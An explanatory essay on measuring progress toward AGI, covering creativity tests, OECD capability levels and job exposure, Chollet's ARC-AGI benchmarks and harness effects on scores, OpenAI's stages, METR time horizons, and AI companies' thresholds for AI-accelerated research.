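The order of the levels is questionable. Plenty of people can write a decent wedding speech, which is at level 4, but very few could devise the strategies for which AlphaZero was rated level 3. AlphaZero also met only part of the level 3 description. Its chess surprised experts, but it learned each game separately and carried no ideas from one domain to another. Its rating therefore shows only that a machine had produced surprising work in a narrow field.

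The usual definition of creative work requires both novelty and quality because either alone is too easy to achieve, novelty by typing random letters and quality by copying a sonnet. Novelty is easier to measure. A program can check how many of a text's word sequences already appear in a model's training data, although it would miss close paraphrases, and outsiders can't run it if the developer keeps the data private.

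Quality is harder to score because it depends on the purpose of the work and the taste of the judge. Critics disagree, opinions change over time, and sales partly reflect marketing. Some tests largely leave quality out of the score. The Alternative Uses Test, for example, asks for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and gives credit for unconventional answers regardless of whether they would work.

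This difficulty explains why Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of Google DeepMind's ten faculties and would test only the abilities that contribute to it. This makes a profile easier to score, but the profile might not reveal that a system could switch easily between ways of thinking and still produce nothing but clichés. Creativity's dependence on other abilities can't be the whole reason for the omission, because the list includes problem solving and social cognition, which are also composites.

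The Lovelace Test tries to do without a judge of quality. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed it in 2001 and named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output comes from a process the machine can repeat, and not from a hardware fault.
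- The machine's designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

The last condition was hard to meet for programs that people wrote line by line, but it is ambiguous for neural networks. Perhaps no language model passes, because developers can describe in general how a model chooses each word. But they usually can't trace why it wrote a particular sentence, so perhaps every model passes, even if it writes badly. A model could also stop passing when researchers learn to read its inner workings better, although its writing would be the same.

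Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test, from 2014, is more practical. A human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work that meets chosen constraints, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him and a talking cat helps her save the world. A referee confirms that the request is reasonable for an average person. The evaluator then adds constraints until the machine fails, and its score is the number of rounds it passes. This measures flexibility well, but a system can satisfy every constraint with a bad story.

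### Counting a model's ideas

A more recent experiment measures creativity by how many different ideas a model can produce before it runs out. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, wrote 155 open-ended questions in six sciences, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature. They gave the questions to 30 versions of 19 models. Each model gave one idea at a time and could see its earlier answers. The round ended when an idea was incoherent or too similar to a previous one, and the score was the number of valid ideas.

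A computer measured novelty by converting each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists:

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier idea

An idea with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one would have a novelty of 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.15, so it would end the round. A second AI model, o1-mini, also judged novelty and rated coherence from 0 to 100, and any coherence score below 15 failed.

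Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it. GPT-4o averaged about 10, and versions of o3 about 25. Models that did well on a similar test of general creativity tended to do well on this one too (correlation 0.76), but the rankings differed. The strongest models also varied the most, giving dozens of ideas for some questions and very few for others. Teams of different models scored higher than any single model.

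The gaps between scores exaggerate the differences in skill, because one bad idea ends the round. If a model has the same chance p of failing at each idea, it produces (1 − p)/p valid ideas on average. A score of 10 corresponds to a failure rate of about 9%, 18 to about 5%, and 33 to about 3%. In practice, failure becomes more likely as the list grows, so these rates are only averages.

The experiment provides good evidence that reasoning helps models keep producing varied ideas, but much less evidence about whether those ideas are creative. Mathur and colleagues compared each idea with the model's own earlier answers rather than the scientific literature, so a textbook method counted as new the first time the model suggested it. A coherence score of 15 out of 100 is a very low standard of quality, and nobody carried out the proposed experiments. The models were also several generations old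 when the paper came out in May 2026.

### Do mathematical discoveries count?

Mathematics avoids part of the quality problem, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Genewein and colleagues cite AI work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis that refuted a conjecture on which many other results depended. The work was valuable, new and surprising, the three qualities that define level 3. It therefore contradicts the OECD's reason for placing language models at level 2, which was that a system trained on human writing can't produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge.

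The result also bears on level 5, which requires work that transforms a field. But level 5 also calls for a system that decides what to create and when, based on its own goals. The conjecture was already famous, so settling it doesn't show that an AI would have thought of the question. It also doesn't show that AI can meet the requirements of level 4, such as matching the tone of a letter to the mood of a grieving nation. A system can therefore meet part of level 5 without clearly meeting level 4. The scale covers both the work and how the system came to make it, so an expert would have to choose which to rate.

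### From levels to occupations

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to build its AI Exposure Measure, which compares AI's level in each of the nine abilities with the level an occupation requires. The result is a "capability gap", and a smaller gap means the occupation is more exposed.

The 2025 report illustrates the approach with one part of a teacher's job, adapting methods and materials to pupils' different needs. The OECD tentatively judged that this requires level 5 in language, to explain things clearly to children of different backgrounds and abilities. It also requires level 4 in problem solving, to work out what is stopping a pupil from understanding, and level 5 in social interaction, to respond to emotions and keep the class motivated. Subtracting the 2024 ratings gives the following gaps:

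| Ability | Level the task requires | AI's level in November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A simple sum gives a gap of 7. If a new edition raised AI's rating to level 4 in both language and problem solving, the sum would fall to 4, although teaching would not have changed. The remaining gap would be mostly social, which suggests that AI might prepare the materials while the teacher handled the class.

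The 2026 measure covers about 900 occupations. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but LPL's chief economist sees potential* (2026), office and administrative support has the smallest overall gap, at 0.8, and billing clerks and data entry workers have gaps at or near zero. Production work has a gap of 2.0, food preparation and serving 2.5, and sales 2.6. Educational and legal occupations both have a gap of 5.8, and community and social service occupations have the largest, at 6.4. The OECD describes these figures as potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and what people want.

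The calculation treats levels as measurements with equal steps. Adding gaps together also assumes that a step in vision is worth the same as a step in social interaction, which nothing in the scales supports. An occupation for which AI is one level short in three abilities has the same total as one for which it is three levels short in a single ability, but an advance of one level in every ability would close the gaps only for the first. A gap of zero doesn't guarantee that any product can do the job, since the ratings may come from different systems that nobody has combined.

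The age of the ratings matters even more. The most recent published ones predate o3, so AI may already have risen a level in some abilities. InvestmentNews reports that a one-level rise in AI's cognitive abilities would spread exposure beyond clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management. By the current figures, food preparation is more exposed than computer and mathematical work, although Todd judged that models were already expert at coding tasks of several hours in early 2026. A government that used the measure to decide whom to retrain could therefore start with clerks and overlook programmers.

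## ARC-AGI and the measurement of adaptation

The scales described so far mostly grade what a system can already do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a task they know about in advance by building the knowledge into the program or training it on unlimited data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, and published a set of puzzles to test this. ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, is the third version of that test.

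A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program, however, may owe its skill entirely to its programmers and be unable to learn anything else. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself learning new skills. He doesn't object to measuring skill when skill is all that's needed, as when a post office buys software to read postcodes.

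### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as an average over many tasks. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, a task contributes:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is the score the system reaches. The other three terms depend on the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, which Chollet writes as H(solution).

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before it starts practising: (H(solution) − H(solution | system)) / H(solution). The second H is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution with the untrained system to draw on.
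- Experience is the share that practice supplies. Only information that is relevant and new to the system counts, so repeating a lesson it has already learned adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from someone who has both the untrained system and the simplest rule that fits all the practice.

One of Chollet's examples shows how a rule can fit the training examples and still fail the test. Suppose a system is trained on two numbers, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the test number, −0.1, is also "true". A program that copies the label of the nearest training number gets this right.

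The following invented figures show how the formula treats two systems that reach the same skill, set here at 1:

| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| System B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

System A started with most of the answer while System B had to work out most of it, and System B's intelligence score under the formula is more than 13 times as high.

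Nobody can compute priors, experience or generalisation difficulty for a large model. Their definitions depend on the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that program for every output. Researchers can find an upper limit on the length by writing a short program, but priors and experience are differences between two such lengths, and upper limits on two numbers don't limit the difference between them. Chollet calls it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. Testers can measure skill, and they can count examples or moves as a rough substitute for experience.

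Chollet therefore designed a test that holds the other terms roughly constant. Its tasks are new, each comes with only a few examples, and they require only "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes the assumptions that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. He recommends comparing only test-takers with similar priors. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has very different priors from a person, which is a problem for all three versions of the test.

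A more basic objection comes from a speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, who doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could act on, and does not claim that his is the "one true" definition.

### From puzzles to games

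Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, and the answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker must choose the size of the answer grid and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

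The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI tests and an annual contest. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the original format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in which the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or how to win.

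ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed in spring 2026 at cd82, a game in which the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint until it matches a pattern in the corner of the screen. By its sixth move, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had seen one key rotate the container and another apply the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for other games, including ones about falling sand. In another game, ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did, but it never found the correct rule, which the second level required.

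### How moves become a score

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people needed. For each level it completes:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If people needed 10 moves, a system that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%, but testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number. A system that uses fewer moves than people did can earn up to 115% on a level. The extra credit can offset a low score on another level of the same game, though a game's total can't exceed 100%.

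Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes complete the first level by luck. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. A system that plays the first four levels as efficiently as people but fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. A system that completes all five but takes twice as many moves as people gets only 25%. A low score can therefore mean either that a system failed to work out the games or that it used too many moves to solve them.

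About ten people tried each game, and the human figure for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out the people who gave up. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48%. A system that scores 100% is therefore as efficient as a typical successful player and well ahead of the average person who tried. Ten players per game are too few to show whether the system reaches the 90th or 99th percentile of people, as Google DeepMind's higher levels would require.

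In terms of Chollet's formula, counting moves measures only the experience a system gathers during the game. The count leaves out how long the system thinks between moves and everything it learned in training. The foundation tries to make that training irrelevant by leaving words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games and by making the private games unlike the 25 public ones. But models have still read about many video games. That knowledge misled GPT-5.5 in cd82, but it could help a better model, and the score wouldn't show how much.

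The construct validity of ARC-AGI-3 is also disputed. People see coloured shapes on a screen, while the models usually receive each frame as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has the subtitle "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". If that is right, low scores partly measure trouble with seeing. The foundation disagrees, and points to a game in which Opus 4.6 received frames in the same format both times but scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with strategies written by researchers. This shows that the format didn't make the game impossible, but the strategies may have made the frames easier to interpret.

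### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The table combines contest results with official scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and its other publications. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | contest winner | about 20% | | |
| 2024 | leading contest entry | 53.5% | | |
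| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | | |
| 2025 | contest winner | | 24% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
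| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The 2020 winner searched through huge numbers of possible programs, and the leading 2024 entries adjusted a neural network's weights on each puzzle's examples before answering. Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1, however large they were. That changed with o3, which works through a problem at length before answering and did better when ARC Prize allowed it more computing power. The foundation concluded that such models had some "fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and that earlier models had lacked it.

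In 2019, Chollet suggested that a system at human level on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. Later results don't support his suggestion. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 but only 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation took rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that models had become good at reasoning, which also made them useful as programmers. But it suspected that they had also practised on similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as bare numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times. Chollet had warned that training of this kind can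 raise a system's skill at a task without improving its ability to generalise. Gemini's use of the colours shows that its training included ARC material, but doesn't prove that its score came from such practice.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams have since passed the 85% needed for the grand prize on ARC-AGI-2's fully private puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. No model's developer has seen these puzzles, so leaked answers can't explain the result, though training on similar puzzles still could.

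Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. The best system in a July 2025 preview was a small network built for the games, which scored 12.58% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). General models scored 0.5% or less at the launch in March 2026, but by November models from three companies were above 97%. Smaller models remain far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November, so the test can still distinguish between systems below the frontier, though no longer between the best ones.

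ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. But GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that the strongest models either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people.

### GPT-6 Astra's two results

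The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it summarises long histories instead of dropping them. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
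| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures come from different rows. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum to 80 points at low. Effort matters a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, presumably because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again at every move. At maximum effort, the full run cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

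The bottom row suggests that hidden reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when it should have had little hidden reasoning to keep. The fuller record of the game probably accounts for much of that gain. Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because with reasoning off it did its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness preserves. If so, the standard harness puts models that rely on hidden reasoning at a disadvantage.

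OpenAI had made a similar complaint in July. At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without company-specific features keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result since September.

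The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes its title from the gap between Astra's scores. Comparing Astra with Sol shows that the title goes too far:

| Model, at maximum effort | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Sol scored far lower than Astra with similar help, even though Sol played the easier public games. Both the harness and the model made a large difference. A fair measure of progress between the models compares the two figures in the same column, where the conditions are similar. Some comparisons set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's official 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

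### Does a level belong to the model or the system?

*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), an article on what would count as the arrival of AGI, describes 62.7% as closer to the ability of a single model and 99.9% as the result of an optimised system. This is reasonable, but the lower score also depends on a harness, as every score does. A model that kept nothing between moves couldn't learn a game, so the standard harness also supplies a memory, though a more limited one.

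An adaptation level therefore has to be assigned to a model in a stated harness, much as a driving level is assigned to a feature and not to the whole car. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what a user gets, since OpenAI's own products retain the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. Burnell and colleagues would use the 99.9% score because they would grade the whole system.

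It matters more whether a harness was built for general use or for the test. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it refused to put specially designed harnesses on its official leaderboard, because their scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed them. Its early trials supported that decision, since strategies that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game left it at 0% in another. Astra's adapter contains no strategies for the games, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

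*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open Chinese model that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public contest leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. The system tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files for later use. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, so it learns each one as it plays. But he designed its method of learning for this contest, and he credits the result to many such choices together. The score is therefore good evidence that systems using little compute can adapt within this kind of game, but only weak evidence that the underlying model would adapt elsewhere.

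Tools raise the same issue. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it built one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. Human testers had no tools, not even a scratch pad, so Astra's results from this run can't be compared directly with theirs.

### What a perfect score leaves open

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI. It repeated the warning when Astra saturated the test, while OpenAI's president was welcoming the AGI era. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI must be able to learn everything that people can learn, just as efficiently. The test's games sample only one kind of skill. They have fixed rules, change only when the player moves and always have a way to win, none of which is true of running a business or raising a child.

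The history of the test supports the warning. Models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3, and a fourth version might expose another gap. ARC Prize intends the series to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. This makes ARC-AGI harder to use for assigning levels, because the standard changes with each version. A grade based on it has to specify the version.

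Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI requires a general system to learn new skills but provides no test of this. ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of that requirement, with a set procedure, a human comparison and a pass mark. On that part, Astra with its adapter meets the standard of the median successful player.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, proposed a broader account of adaptation in a 2025 overview of the field. He follows the AI researcher Pei Wang in treating intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to choose which experiments are worth doing, plan them, carry them out and learn about cause and effect from the results. It would also have to judge when to stop exploring and use what it knows.

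ARC-AGI-3 tests some of this on a small scale, since a player must experiment to find out what the keys do. But its designers have decided that there is something to discover and hidden a goal for the player to find. A scientist must choose the question, and may spend years on one that has no answer. Bennett's definition captures this better than any collection of games, but he provides no test, units or threshold, and scientists vary widely. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation in its next benchmark, which would bring the two approaches closer.

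Bennett's idea of efficiency covers energy as well as data, while ARC-AGI-3's score counts only moves, so a run's energy use and price don't affect it. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy a human brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game across the 55 private games. That price includes hardware and profit as well as power, so comparing the two costs exaggerates the difference in energy.

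## Levels defined by the work AI can do, up to improving AI itself

Some scales name their levels after jobs because employers want to know which work AI can take over. ARC-AGI-3 instead measures how efficiently a system learns a small game. The job-based scales start with conversation or programming and end with AI that runs an organisation or designs better AI.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose 40 of every 100 workers have desk jobs and together earn 60% of all wages. An AI that outperforms all of them but can't do physical work would meet the definition by share of wages but not by share of workers. AI also changes which work is valuable. If it does bookkeeping almost for free, bookkeeping stops being worth much, and the work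 that still commands a high price is the work AI does badly. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly relied on a profit figure instead.

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a scale of five stages. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages, taken from a company document that Bloomberg reproduced, and PYMNTS describes them more fully. The descriptions don't include tests for whether a system has reached a stage, so the table's last column gives suggested evidence for each one.

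| Stage | What the AI can do | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | converse in everyday language | people hold long conversations with it and rate the replies |
| 2. Reasoners | solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate | new problems in many fields, given to the system and to people with doctorates in those fields |
| 3. Agents | spend several days acting for a user | real projects of that length, with checks on the results and on any unwanted actions |
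| 4. Innovators | help to invent things | inventions that experts judge new and useful, with a record of who contributed what |
| 5. Organizations | do the work of an organisation | a business that AI runs for a year alongside similar ones that people run |

OpenAI placed itself at level 1 and believed it was approaching level 2. In a post quoted by 311 Institute, it called the levels a work in progress. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders can change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. The company therefore defines the levels and also decides which one it has reached.

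Whether a system reaches stage 4 depends on how the stage is worded. Axios describes it as AI that can "aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes AI that can develop innovations. Axios's wording is so loose that even a search engine could meet it. At stage 5, the result depends on which organisation the testers choose, since a two-person design studio is much easier to replace than a hospital.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since no stage has that name. Stage 5 may be too high, because organisations do things that no individual can. A system could match any single person at every kind of work and still not reach Stage 5. Stage 4 may be too low, because invention is only a small part of the economy's work.

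### Do the stages have to come in order?

General-purpose AI has roughly followed the first three stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar sequence at the company. From 2023, staff there used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 they used agents that wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026 they had agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents.

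Some narrow systems have met the description of a later stage without meeting that of an earlier one. AlphaFold helped biologists make discoveries but could not hold a conversation, and a spam filter acts on its owner's behalf for years without reasoning. A general system could also reach stage 4 while still unable to do some of the work in stage 3. For example, Anthropic had Claude agents design and run their own research experiments, which is enough for "aid in invention". That doesn't show that the same agents could manage a bathroom renovation, a kind of project that Todd found too hard for the models of early 2026.

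Stage 5 probably depends on the others, since an organisation has to communicate, solve problems and finish long projects. The order of the lower stages is a forecast of how AI will develop. A tester could avoid relying on that forecast by reporting separately whether a system passes each stage.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses five milestones that are more specific than OpenAI's stages:

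- An automated coder can replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company.
- A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
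- An artificial superintelligence surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

The first three milestones concern only AI research, because the group expects AI that automates research to lead to the other two. A system could therefore reach the third milestone and still be a poor teacher or negotiator. The automated coder has the most obvious test. A company could stop its programmers from writing or fixing code for several months and see whether its work slowed down.

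The measure of superiority in the third and fifth milestones tries to solve a problem at the top of Google DeepMind's matrix, where "better than every human" covers both a narrow win and an overwhelming one. The rule is simple if the task has a natural unit. If the median professional scores M and the best human scores B, a superintelligence must score at least:

S = B + 2(B − M)

Suppose the median programmer fixes a certain kind of bug in 60 minutes and the best programmer does it in 20. The required performance depends on how the tester expresses those same two results:

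| Unit | Median | Best human | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed per hour | 1 | 3 | 7, or one every 8.6 minutes |
| Ratio of speeds | 1 | 3 times the median | 9 times the best human, or one every 2.2 minutes |
| Minutes per bug | 60 | 20 | −60 |

By the last unit, the system would need a completion time of minus one hour, which is impossible. Percentage scores have a similar problem because they can't exceed 100%. If the median professional gets 80% of a test right and the best gets 95%, a superintelligence would need 125%.

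Many tasks, such as writing a good novel or choosing a promising research question, have no natural unit. One remedy is to use Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points in chess. If the median professional player had a rating of 2,500 and the best had 2,850, a superintelligence would need 3,550. The best player would score about 88% against the median one, counting a draw as half a win, and the superintelligence would score about 98% against the best. Judges could rate novels in the same way by comparing them in pairs.

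This works only while the judges can tell which novel is better and the best humans still win occasionally. If the AI won every comparison, the results would show that it was ahead but put no upper limit on the gap. For research questions, the judges might have to wait years to learn which choice was right.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses a time horizon to measure how much work a model can do alone. METR first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

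The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 99% figure extrapolates too far to be reliable, but it shows that a 12-hour 50% horizon does not guarantee high reliability on short tasks.

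METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is two working days, close to the "several days" of OpenAI's stage 3, though only at a 50% success rate. This result was near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Several companies have released stronger models since then.

Anthropic reports that horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The three models it uses as examples don't show this acceleration by themselves, so the claim depends on the longer trend across many models. Their horizons rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 90 minutes a year later (four and a half doublings), and then to 12 hours (only three more).

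A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long an AI can work without supervision. A model may finish a 12-hour task in 30 minutes, or run for days on something a person could do in an hour. The tasks also need clear instructions and a result that testers can score, which suits programming better than managing people or settling a dispute. The AI Futures Project extrapolates time horizons to forecast the automated coder, which is reasonable for software work, but extending the forecast to "virtually all cognitive tasks" requires evidence from other kinds of work.

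Google DeepMind's autonomy levels describe how people divide work with an AI, while a time horizon measures how much of that work the AI could complete alone.

### Company thresholds for AI research

Self-improvement is a criterion mainly in AI companies' safety policies, because AI that speeds up AI research could lead to other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. In 2025, Anthropic split its criterion into two thresholds: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

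Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a single threshold that the company can reach in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

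For the second route, Anthropic compares its progress with both the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much and the rate it would expect without AI's help. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, which together improve models as much as a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling that rate would mean improving models in one year as much as an 81-fold increase in compute would (9 × 9).

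Other companies have set different thresholds. The highest in OpenAI's 2025 policy could be met by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Doubling the rate of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy included a threshold for AI that could fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost.

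In public discussion, people often conflate three claims: that AI writes code, that AI speeds up research, and that a system improves itself unaided. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### AI writing code

This is the easiest of the three to measure. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

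In a July note, METR (2026) suggests several reasons for the difference. AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same task. It may also write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, working more than 20 times as fast as a person but producing code with only 5% to 20% of the usual value. At 5%, twenty scripts would be worth as much as one ordinary script.

Other parts of the job also limit the gain. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and AI makes it eight times faster, the week's work goes only 1.8 times faster (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

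### AI speeding up research

On narrow research tasks, the improvement is large and well measured. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, but the comparison between models is fair because they all started from the same program.

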